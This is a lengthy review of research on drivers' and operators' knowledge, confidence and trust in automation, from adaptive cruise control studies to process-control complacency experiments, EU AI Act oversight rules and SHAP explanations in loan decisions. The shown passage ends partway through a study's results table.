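Carney, Gaspar and colleagues recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. The analysis covers 37 of them, because two repeatedly failed to report their mileage. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, published the study in 2022 as *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*.

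The owners took the same test six times over about six months. It had 20 true-or-false questions and three pictures of traffic situations, for which they had to predict what the car would do and why. Eight questions were about functions and 15 about limitations. Owners also rated their confidence in each true-or-false answer. The average results, in per cent, were:

| Week | Functions | Limitations | All questions | Confidence |
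|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 57.5 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 88.5 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 64.5 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| 24 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 74.9 | 84.1 |

Knowledge of functions stayed near 88 per cent. Knowledge of limitations rose from 57.5 to 65.9 per cent, although a change that large could still be chance (p = 0.07). Someone who guessed every true-or-false answer and left the pictures blank would score about 40 per cent on limitations on average. The evidence that confidence rose was much stronger (p < 0.001).

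Owners did almost all their learning about the system's limitations in the first two months. From week 8 to week 24, their knowledge rose by only 0.3 points, while their confidence rose by another 3.9.

Averages hide large differences between owners, so Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their scores and confidence at week 24:

| Group at week 24 | Owners | Final score | Change in score | Final confidence | Change in confidence |
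|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, high confidence | 10 | 90.5 | +15.2 | 93.6 | +19.2 |
| High score, lower confidence | 8 | 87.5 | +25.0 | 75.0 | +2.8 |
| Low score, high confidence | 12 | 67.0 | −3.6 | 89.8 | +18.5 |
| Low score, lower confidence | 7 | 51.6 | −11.2 | 71.1 | +8.9 |

The largest group, with 12 owners, is the most worrying. Their average score fell by 3.6 points to 67.0, while their confidence rose by 18.5 points to 89.8. The ten owners with high scores and high confidence gained about as much confidence, but they had learned a good deal.

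The fall in the group's score means little on its own, because one question out of 23 is worth 4.3 points and these owners lost less than that on average. Grouping people by their final scores also exaggerates such changes, because someone who happens to do badly on the last test is put in a low-scoring group and seems to have got worse. It is safer to conclude that the 12 owners learned nothing measurable in six months and became much surer of their answers.

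### Why the confidence figure is not a probability

The figures 89.8 and 67.0 are on different scales, so the gap between them can't be read as 22.8 points of overconfidence. Owners rated their confidence as none, slight, moderate or high. Carney and colleagues scored these from 1 to 4 and divided by 4, so an owner with no confidence in any answer would still get 25 per cent. "Moderate" confidence counts as 75 per cent, but an owner who chose it did not necessarily expect to be right three times out of four.

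Another reasonable scale would start at zero. The group's final average of 89.8 per cent corresponds to 3.592 on the 1-to-4 scale, which would then become

(3.592 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 86.4 per cent.

Their first-week confidence would change more, from 71.3 per cent on the published scale to 61.7 per cent on the other. They scored 70.6 that week, so they look almost perfectly calibrated on the first scale and about nine points underconfident on the second. On both scales, their confidence rose a lot and ended well above their score.

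The comparison is rough for other reasons too. The score includes the three pictures, for which owners gave no confidence ratings. The published confidence figures also combine functions and limitations, so some of the increase may be justified. An owner who correctly answers nearly nine in ten questions about functions should feel sure about those. To measure calibration properly, researchers would need to ask owners how likely each answer was to be right and report the two kinds of question separately. The test also described a typical system, and the owners' cars had different ones, so an answer that was right for someone's own car might have counted as wrong.

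Fatigue or heavy traffic can't explain wrong answers to a questionnaire. It is harder to rule out the system's good record as a cause of the rising confidence, because every uneventful trip both shows owners how the functions work and adds to that record.

### Whether better knowledge leads to earlier intervention

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, compared drivers with strong and weak mental models in a University of Iowa simulator. They screened 231 people with four questions about adaptive cruise control and left out the 91 who got exactly two right. Of the rest, 78 took part, half of them low scorers and half high scorers. Training then widened the difference, because the weak group learned only how to work the controls while the strong group also studied diagrams of the system's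 limitations. After training, the weak group correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about functions but only 47 per cent of those about limitations. The strong group scored 94 and 92 per cent.

Each driver then spent about 40 minutes on a simulated highway with six edge cases, which are rare situations at or beyond a system's limits. The cruise control did not respond at all to the hazards in three of them: a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car ahead that drifted towards the shoulder.

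Among drivers who switched the system off in these situations, the strong group tended to do so sooner (p = 0.07) and stayed farther from the hazard (p = 0.04). Five drivers in the weak group and two in the strong group hit the motorcycle, and one in the strong group hit the drifting car. Drivers with higher test scores tended to react faster in all three situations (correlations between −0.31 and −0.36).

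Gaspar and colleagues think the weak group was slower to realize that the car would not respond. They cite a study by Victor and colleagues of a more automated car, in which some drivers looked at an object in the road several seconds before hitting it but did nothing to avoid it. Knowledge may also affect where drivers look in ordinary conditions. *Advanced vehicle technology* (2021), which also reports on 78 simulator drivers, found that those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early on.

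The strong group's performance can't be attributed to the training alone. Eighteen of its members had already driven a car with adaptive cruise control, compared with three in the weak group, and people weren't randomly assigned to the groups.

The weak group also felt it had learned more than its training covered. Thirty-six of its 39 members said their knowledge of the system's functions and limitations had improved, almost as many as in the strong group (37 of 39). The weak group may have learned something from the drive, but the result is still a reason to be careful with short courses that teach only the controls.

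After six months, Carney and colleagues put 27 of their new owners through the same edge cases in a simulator. The pandemic and a technical fault kept the others from taking part. The owners' test scores did not predict how soon they reacted in any of the three situations where the cruise control did nothing. But when Carney and colleagues combined these owners with the drivers from the earlier study, drivers with higher scores tended to react sooner in all three.

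Carney and colleagues blame the small sample for the first result, and they may be right. With 27 people, a correlation has to be about 0.38 in size to reach statistical significance, which is larger than any Gaspar and colleagues found. But the combined result doesn't show that scores predict reactions among ordinary owners. The strong group had both high scores and a recent lesson on the system's limitations, and the weak group had neither. That difference alone could produce a correlation in the combined data, even if scores predicted nothing within any group. The same problem affects the correlations in the earlier study. There is better evidence that people who already know a fair amount, and have just learned more about the limitations, react sooner than people who know little.

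As a group, the owners scored higher than the weak group and lower than the strong group. They reacted faster than the weak group to the drifting car and slower than the strong group to the motorcycle. Carney and colleagues conclude that six months of driving helped drivers less than a short but thorough introduction. That is plausible, but the people who received the introduction knew more to begin with and took the test immediately afterwards.

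### Practice with edge cases

Simulators can expose drivers to system limitations that they may rarely meet on the road, an approach researchers have also tried with automation outside driving. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues used it in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023), also published by the AAA Foundation. Sixteen people with little or no experience of adaptive cruise control each took four simulator drives about a week apart. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems, the industry's name for such features.) Each drive had five events. For a randomly chosen half of the drivers, three were routine edge cases, such as fog or slow traffic, and two were harmless events, such as passing a row of billboards. The other half had rare edge cases, such as a swerving car ahead, in place of the harmless events.

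After each drive, participants rated 54 statements about the system and their confidence in each rating. The scoring punished confident mistakes heavily, with a range from −30 for a completely wrong answer given with high confidence to +15 for a completely right one. The two groups' average results were:

| Measure | Routine edge cases only | Routine and rare edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | 5.8 | 8.1 |
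| Trust | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Mental demand | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Switched the system off in routine edge cases | 25.8% | 15.6% |

Drivers who met rare edge cases knew more about the system, trusted it less and found driving with it more demanding. They also switched it off less often in the routine edge cases, even though their trust appeared better calibrated. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that routine problems may have seemed less serious to drivers who had seen worse, but they don't have enough evidence to say whether this is the reason.

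The difference in knowledge is also less certain than it looks. The group with rare edge cases met five edge cases per drive instead of three, so the number may have mattered more than the rarity. Each group had only eight people, and nobody tested their knowledge before the first drive. The gap was already there after that drive, and the two groups then improved at similar rates. One group may have learned more during the first drive, or it may have known more from the start.

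Other studies differ on how failures affect trust. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), drivers who experienced a system failure formed more accurate mental models but trusted the system as much as before.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) asked 40 simulator drivers to rate their trust eight times during each drive. The car was more automated than one with adaptive cruise control, and drivers could watch videos while it drove. When it swerved badly into the next lane, trust dropped at once but later recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more during the failure and less again as soon as it ended. The recovery in trust may have been reasonable, since the car was driving properly again. But if drivers react the same way to a limitation that will return, a single bad experience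 may not keep them watchful for long.

### Knowledge, confidence and trust in surveys

Mason, Carney and colleagues surveyed 2,529 US adults for the AAA Foundation about adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, which helps steer the car within its lane (*Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users*, 2023). They compared the quarter of respondents who knew most with the quarter who knew least. Both groups tended to understand the basic functions of adaptive cruise control but differed on its limitations. The two groups rated their own knowledge about equally, and the group that knew less trusted the systems more.

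Mason and colleagues found the same four combinations of knowledge and confidence as Carney and colleagues. The people with weak knowledge and high confidence used both systems most often and rated their own driving as safer and more confident than the other groups did. Owners of the systems were more confident than non-owners but not more knowledgeable. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether frequent use made people overconfident or confident people used the systems more.

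In another AAA Foundation study, described in AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, drivers became more comfortable with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping but were less likely to use them in heavy traffic or bad weather. A driver who avoids obviously difficult conditions may still not know that the system might miss a motorcycle on a clear day.

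Earlier surveys had found that many owners did not know the system's limitations. Huang and colleagues report that only 42 per cent of the owners in Dickie and Boyle's survey knew of all three limitations listed. In a later survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, 47 per cent of owners held mistaken beliefs, for example that the system had no trouble on curvy roads or when approaching a stationary vehicle. Among people who did not own such a car, those with a better understanding of the systems trusted them less.

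Not all studies find that relationship. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies, mostly of cars that both steer and control their speed. Some found that drivers who understood the systems better trusted them more, some found that they trusted them less, and some found no relationship. Better knowledge should lower the trust of people who overestimate a system and raise the trust of people who underestimate it, so average trust could rise or fall. A survey that measures only average trust can't show whether drivers' trust better matches what the systems can do.

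### Cars that steer as well

Many newer cars combine adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and some also change lanes by themselves. Manufacturers often sell these features under one name, such as Tesla's Autopilot, although the driver must still supervise them. Huang and colleagues surveyed 287 Chinese owners of such cars and did not name the separate features in their questions, because drivers may think of the package as a single system.

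The owners scored 68.4 out of 100 on speed-control functions, 56.2 on lane centering, 56.0 on newer functions such as automatic lane changes, and 62.2 on limitations. The scoring gave partial credit for answers near the right end of a six-point scale. If half the statements were true, someone who always chose an answer near the middle would get about 50. So these owners knew little about the steering functions, while drivers in the American studies did well on the functions of adaptive cruise control alone. The owners still gave the systems an average of 4.1 out of 5 for trust.

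Among owners with less than a month's experience, those with moderate knowledge trusted the systems most, scoring 1.2 points higher than the group with the weakest knowledge and 1.4 points higher than the group with the strongest. This fits the idea that a little familiarity can make people overconfident, but only 23 owners were that new, spread over four groups. Among owners with more than a year's experience, trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The survey compared different people at each stage, so it doesn't show that anyone's trust changed.

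The Department for Transport cites studies in which drivers trusted adaptive cruise control more than lane keeping, and automatic lane changes least. But drivers can judge each feature sensibly and still be wrong about which ones are active. In one study, turning the wheel slightly or bumping the cruise control stalk could switch the system off without the driver noticing. In another, drivers sometimes thought the car was still driving itself after it had returned to manual control, often because the display was unclear. The pilots of Asiana Flight 214 made a similar mistake about their autothrottle. A clearer display could help even if drivers learned nothing more about the system.

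The Department for Transport also describes a survey of more than 700 people in which only 9 per cent knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Two of the studies it reviews found that owners of cars with these combined systems knew no more about them than people who had never owned one. Two also found that drivers rated their own understanding highly but did poorly on tests, especially about limitations. The department treats Huang and colleagues' survey as an exception, because owners who said they were more familiar with the systems generally did know more.

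Some owners do not know which features their cars have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners in mid-2025. According to a catalogue, all their cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Yet 17.1 per cent said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4 per cent said it had no lane keeping. They were slightly more confident about lane keeping, with 77.5 per cent very or fully confident in their answer, compared with 73.4 per cent for adaptive cruise control.

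Owners who were confident and right often said they had used the feature, while those who were confident and wrong were less likely to mention using it or hearing about it from a dealer. But every car in the survey had both features, so owners who assumed that a new car has every feature answered correctly. The survey could not detect people who believe their car has a feature it lacks, which may be the more dangerous mistake.

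### Results from the road and from simulators

Studies on real roads show that drivers learn from experience, but unevenly. In a study by Beggiato and colleagues, described by Carney and colleagues, 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding improved steeply on the first drive and leveled off after the fifth, but they seemed less aware of limitations they had not encountered. In another on-road study, by Novakazi and colleagues, situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped them develop better mental models. Both studies examined experience rather than training.

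The evidence that drivers react sooner when taught a system's limitations comes from simulators, as does the evidence on planned practice with edge cases. Carney and colleagues studied owners who learned on the road, but tested their reactions only once, in a simulator at the end of the study, so nobody knows whether those reactions had improved.

Simulators make it safe to study situations that would be dangerous for beginners on a real road, but drivers know they can't be hurt. In the Iowa simulator, the car passed through anything it hit. Drivers met six edge cases in 40 minutes, which may have kept them more alert than a commuter who meets one every few months. The strong group also drove right after its training, so the experiment does not show whether they would still have reacted sooner several months later. Pradhan and colleagues call for a longer study on real roads, and the Department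 for Transport was still asking for such studies in 2026.

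## Laboratory control tasks with several automated aids

Researchers use simulated cockpits and control rooms to study how people supervise several automated aids at once, as car owners often do. In a simulation, they can safely make one aid fail while the rest keep working, which they can't do on a real road. They have tested whether people judge each aid on its own record or judge the whole set together, and whether experiencing failures in training makes people check an aid more carefully.

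### One faulty aid among several

Supervisors with component-specific trust judge each aid separately, while those with system-wide trust treat the aids as one unit, so a failure in one aid lowers their trust in all of them.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of how reliable the system was. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment from a 2010 journal article by Keller and Rice. The aids were right 100, 85 or 75 per cent of the time, and participants could accept or ignore their advice. An unreliable aid lowered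 participants' trust in a reliable one.

With two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system, so Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also dropped the flying task and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread from the faulty aid to the perfect ones. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave people information and feedback about four aids. Overall performance improved, but people still largely treated the aids as one system.

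Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. One aid was either perfect or 70 per cent reliable, and when it was unreliable, participants trusted the others less. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used the same arrangement of gauges in a conference paper, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, and measured how people responded when an aid gave a warning and when it stayed silent. The faulty aid affected both responses to the seven perfect ones, and false alarms did more damage than misses. A supervisor may therefore come to distrust a whole system because one aid gives false alarms, but keep trusting a system in which an aid misses problems.

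Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys, asking 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and 120 people to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Comparison groups read the same story without the failure. People who read about a failure gave lower trust ratings, and the researchers report that this loss of trust spread to unrelated devices such as the autopilot or the brakes. But their main statistical test averages the ratings for the failed device with those for the four others, so it can't show how far the distrust spread. Some spread would also be sensible, because one broken warning light in a rental car is some evidence of how well the company maintains its cars.

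Researchers have more recently found similar effects with AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which one algorithm's poor forecasts made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

### Whether good aids raise trust in a bad one

Overtrust would result if the good aids made a faulty one look better than it is. Keller and Rice's conclusion implies that this happens, because a person who gives every aid the same overall rating must overrate the worst one. The opposite error, distrusting a good aid, wastes time and attention but isn't overtrust.

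The size of the error depends on the number of aids. Suppose a supervisor simply averages. With one perfect aid and one that is 70 per cent reliable, the average is 85, so the supervisor underrates the good aid by 15 points and overrates the bad one by 15. With seven perfect aids and one at 70 per cent, the average is

(7 × 100 + 70) ÷ 8 = 96.25.

The supervisor now underrates each good aid by less than 4 points but overrates the bad one by more than 26. If people averaged like this, a faulty subsystem would be most dangerous in a system where everything else worked well.

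People probably don't simply average across the aids. Distrust still spread in the eight-gauge experiments, where simple averaging would have made the effect very small, so a bad aid may carry more weight than a good one. People also judge the aids partly separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes studies in which people trusted the faulty aid least and the reliable ones somewhat less than before. These experiments mostly show a faulty aid lowering trust in good ones. To measure directly whether good aids raise trust in a faulty one, researchers would need to compare trust in the same faulty aid when people use it alone and when they use it alongside good ones.

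### Experiments in which trust stayed separate

Some experiments contradict the gauge studies. Lopez and colleagues cite work by Lee and Moray from the early 1990s, in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people could lose trust in it without losing trust in the other two. In a 1996 study of the same kind of task, Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to repeat the 1996 study as failed, so that study's result is shaky.

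Lopez and colleagues tried to make people keep their trust separate. They had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different voice and name for each room. For 12 trials every room worked perfectly. For the next 48, the assistant got the living room wrong 40 per cent of the time and said so. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each block:

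| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47.2 | 20.9 | 44.7 | 23.8 |
| Bedroom | 45.2 | 67.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Kitchen | 46.5 | 64.5 | 45.2 | 42.8 |
| Dining room | 45.7 | 63.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |

With four voices, students' trust changed significantly only for the faulty room, but with one voice it changed for every room. Lopez and colleagues read the change across all rooms as a sign of system-wide trust, but trust in the three working rooms rose, when system-wide trust should have made it fall. They also consider a simpler explanation, that students were correcting ratings that had started too low. Those three rooms worked perfectly throughout, so the students who heard one voice ended up with the more accurate view of them. Separate voices kept students' trust in one room from affecting their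 trust in the others, but did not make that trust better calibrated or significantly affect how often students used the assistants.

This experiment showed no sign of upward spread. Trust fell by more than 20 points for the living room in both groups, even though the other three rooms worked perfectly. However, the assistant announced each mistake and named the room, which real systems often fail to do.

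Lopez and colleagues suggest that people judge aids together when they are too busy to judge them separately, since many of the gauge studies imposed time limits, hard tasks or a second task. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because Rice and Geels found the effect without a second task. Experience may also matter, since most of these studies lasted under an hour, and the few that ran over several days are among the only ones that found component-specific trust.

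How far one failure should lower trust in other subsystems depends on whether they share a source of information. The gauges in these experiments worked independently, so a fault in one was no reason to distrust the others. On the Royal Majesty, the map, the chart and the autopilot shared one receiver, so a lost signal was a reason to doubt all three. A supervisor who knows the parts but not which of them share a source has to guess, and after a failure may trust the other parts too much or too little.

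### Training with failures on a simulated spacecraft

Researchers in Berlin tested whether experiencing failures in training reduces overtrust. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system in which five subsystems automatically keep cabin conditions, such as oxygen and temperature, within set limits. When something breaks, an alarm goes off and an aid names the fault and suggests what to do. The supervisor orders a repair from a menu and controls the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. The repair doesn't work if the diagnosis was wrong.

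The supervisor can check the diagnosis first. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that two to four readings are enough to confirm most faults in their version. Each reading appears only when the supervisor clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's log shows what the supervisor looked at. The supervisor must also attend to two smaller tasks, writing down a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appears.

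Researchers can use the log to measure complacency without waiting for an accident. A supervisor who misses a failure may have checked sensibly and been unlucky, so the researchers measure the checking directly. They work out which readings are needed to confirm each diagnosis, then calculate the share of those readings the supervisor opened before ordering the repair. Someone who opens three of four needed readings scores 0.75, and opening other readings doesn't raise the score. This standard is strict, because a busy supervisor might reasonably decide that a partial check of a reliable aid is enough.

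Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this task with 24 participants and found that people checked the aid more thoroughly if they had experienced its failures during training. As their 2006 conference paper describes, one group saw false diagnoses during training, while the other was only told that the aid might fail. Training with failures reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment, 5 of the 24 participants (21 per cent) followed it.

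### What people learn from a missed alarm

The group that received false diagnoses in training did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. They had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but not its alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey therefore ran the experiment with missed alarms in training instead of false diagnoses, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*.

The analysis covered 23 engineering students, who first spent a four-hour session practising how to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session, they all learned to use the aid and were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During this training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half the students and caught all ten for the rest. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, while 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth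 and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| Measure | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 18% | 80% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 18% | 22% |

Trained students were much more likely to notice the first fault the automation missed. By the second, the group that had only been warned had nearly caught up, so they learned roughly the same thing from experiencing one failure as the others had from training. Training still matters, because the first failure of a real life-support system might be fatal. The reason the training worked is less clear, since students who noticed the first missed fault had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who didn't.

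The training had no effect on how people treated diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings they needed, and 74 per cent of all participants followed the false diagnosis. Participants who followed it had opened 49 per cent of the needed readings on the earlier faults, while those who caught it had opened 89 per cent. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading that would have proved it wrong.

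Bahner and colleagues take this as evidence that trust is not system-wide, since people who had learned to doubt the alarm still trusted the diagnosis. They consider this separation desirable, and it is if supervisors know how reliable each function is. But these students had been told that the aid could fail, and most acted on the warning only for the function they had seen fail. Similarly, new drivers in an earlier study seemed less aware of cruise control limitations they had not encountered.

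The students' errors are poor evidence that partial understanding causes overtrust. The students had practised diagnosing faults without the aid, and the readings were available. Complacency explains the result better, though the competing tasks perhaps contributed. It is also unclear why 74 per cent followed a false diagnosis here and only 21 per cent did in the other 2008 experiment. Some participants in that experiment had met false diagnoses in training, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if all five people who made the error had come from a group of 12 without that training, the error rate in that group would have been 42 per cent.

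### Follow-up experiments

Manzey and colleagues then tested whether it matters how much the aid does. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students worked either without an aid or with one of three: an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that carried out the actions once the student agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. Students were similarly complacent with all three, so keeping them involved in the repair did not make them check the diagnosis better. Those who had used the most automated aid had more trouble when they returned to working by hand.

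In a second experiment, which tracked people's behavior over time, a failure changed that behavior more than a period of good performance did. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report the same pattern in *Misuse of automation*. Manzey and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't check all the relevant information. Some see the contradiction and dismiss it. Others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, much as some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator overlooked a change on their screen. Training people to open more readings addresses only the first problem.

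Researchers disagree about how much training helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that both novices and experts show automation bias and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The Berlin experiments are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". They show that practice with a particular failure can make people much better at catching it when it happens again, at least within the same session. They don't show how long the benefit lasts, and the participants were students who had known the system for a day or two.

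### Rail signallers and their own understanding

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed a far more experienced group of 21 British rail signallers, each with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting. The system sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which late trains get priority. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect a poor decision, sometimes by setting a route before the system can. They rarely switch it off completely.

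Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring, 9 per cent intervening (range 1 to 19 per cent) and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system.

Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least, relative to colleagues at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly with "I understand how ARS works", "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does" and "I trust ARS". Signallers who spent more time on other things also found it easier to understand what the system does. No such difference appeared for how much signallers monitored or how competent they thought the system was. Balfe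 and colleagues conclude that in real safety-critical work, where systems are usually reliable, understanding may shape trust more than reliability does.

That conclusion needs care, because nobody tested what the signallers knew. Those who felt they understood the system may have been right, and left it alone because they could tell when it would work well. Or they may have overestimated their understanding and intervened too little. One questionnaire answer hints at the second possibility. The more trusting signallers, who intervened least, were more likely to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although Balfe and colleagues report that it does not indicate which route it is about to set. These signallers may have been thinking of some other kind of information, or may only have disagreed less strongly than their colleagues.

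The study is also small. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity gives 57 tests, of which about three would reach significance by chance. Nine did, all in the direction the researchers expected, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly both times, so a single 90-minute visit is only a rough measure of a signaller's habits.

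Signallers agreed that the system worked well in normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. They were less sure why it made its decisions than what it did. They had apparently learned from five years of seeing it fail during disruption to trust it more in some conditions than in others. The study didn't measure train delays or mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the signallers who intervened more were right to do so.

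### What the EU AI Act asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design and supply high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under a separate article, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

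The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize when action is needed and have enough control to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

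The students in the missed-alarm experiment had the means and much of the preparation that Article 14 describes. They could diagnose faults themselves, open every relevant reading and reject the aid's advice, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail. Even so, 80 per cent of those who had only been warned missed the first fault the aid did not report, and about three-quarters of all the students followed its false diagnosis. Telling staff about automation bias may therefore satisfy the wording of the law without changing much about what they do.

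Practice with failures changed people's behaviour, but mainly for the kind of failure they had practised. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every automated function. Their aid had two functions, an alarm and a diagnosis. A system with ten would need ten such exercises, and up to 45 more to cover failures involving two functions.

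## Explanations, confidence scores and warnings in AI decision aids

The students in the Berlin experiments had to open the relevant readings themselves to check a diagnosis. Many AI decision aids instead show an explanation, a confidence score or a warning about the system's limits next to each answer to help people judge it. These displays can make people feel that they understand an AI better, or trust it more, without helping them reject its wrong answers. It therefore matters a lot whether an experiment measured people's sense of understanding, their trust or their ability to reject wrong answers.

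### What one explanation leaves out

A common kind of explanation, additive feature attribution, splits the AI's prediction into the average prediction plus a contribution from each feature. A feature is a piece of information about the case, such as an applicant's credit record. SHAP, a widely used software package, calculates the contributions using Shapley values, a method from game theory. In principle, it starts from the average prediction, adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's effect can depend on when it is added, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

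As an invented example, suppose a bank predicts the risk that a borrower will default from only two features: whether the applicant has a bad credit record and whether they are self-employed. The four types of applicant are equally common. Here are two models the bank might use:

| Applicant | Risk in Model A | Risk in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad record, self-employed | 70% | 70% |
| Bad record, employee | 50% | 40% |
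| Clean record, self-employed | 30% | 20% |
| Clean record, employee | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

Take a self-employed applicant with a bad record. In Model A, the bad record adds 20 points to the average and self-employment adds 10, whichever comes first. In Model B, the order matters. If the record comes first, the prediction rises from 40 to 55 (the mean of 70 and 40), and self-employment adds the other 15. If self-employment comes first, the prediction rises from 40 to 45 (the mean of 70 and 20), and the record adds 25. Averaged over the two orders, the record again contributes 20 points and self-employment 10. Both models therefore produce the same explanation:

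70 = 40 + 20 + 10.

A loan officer who reads this explanation can't tell which model the bank is using, even though self-employment raises the risk for applicants with a clean record by 20 points in Model A and lowers it by 10 in Model B. The officer might also subtract the 20 points attributed to the record and expect a self-employed applicant with a clean record to have a 50 per cent risk. That is wrong for both models, because the contributions compare an applicant with the average, not with someone who has a clean record.

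The explanation is accurate in both cases, but it doesn't show how the effect of one feature depends on the other. A model with seven features has 21 pairs that might interact. A loan officer who knows each feature's contribution is much like a supervisor who knows the subsystems but not the links between them.

### A test with loan applications

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, ran what they believed was the first systematic test of whether such explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where a real model predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features, which can combine in 384 ways. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with red cells for features that raised the risk and blue cells for those that lowered it. Participants could load 16 more or enter an imaginary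 applicant.

Forty people took part by video call with a researcher present, and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing the effects of particular values and possible interactions. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, predicted its output in eight questions and saw how well they had done. They rated themselves again after each step:

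| Average rating after | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not tested | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

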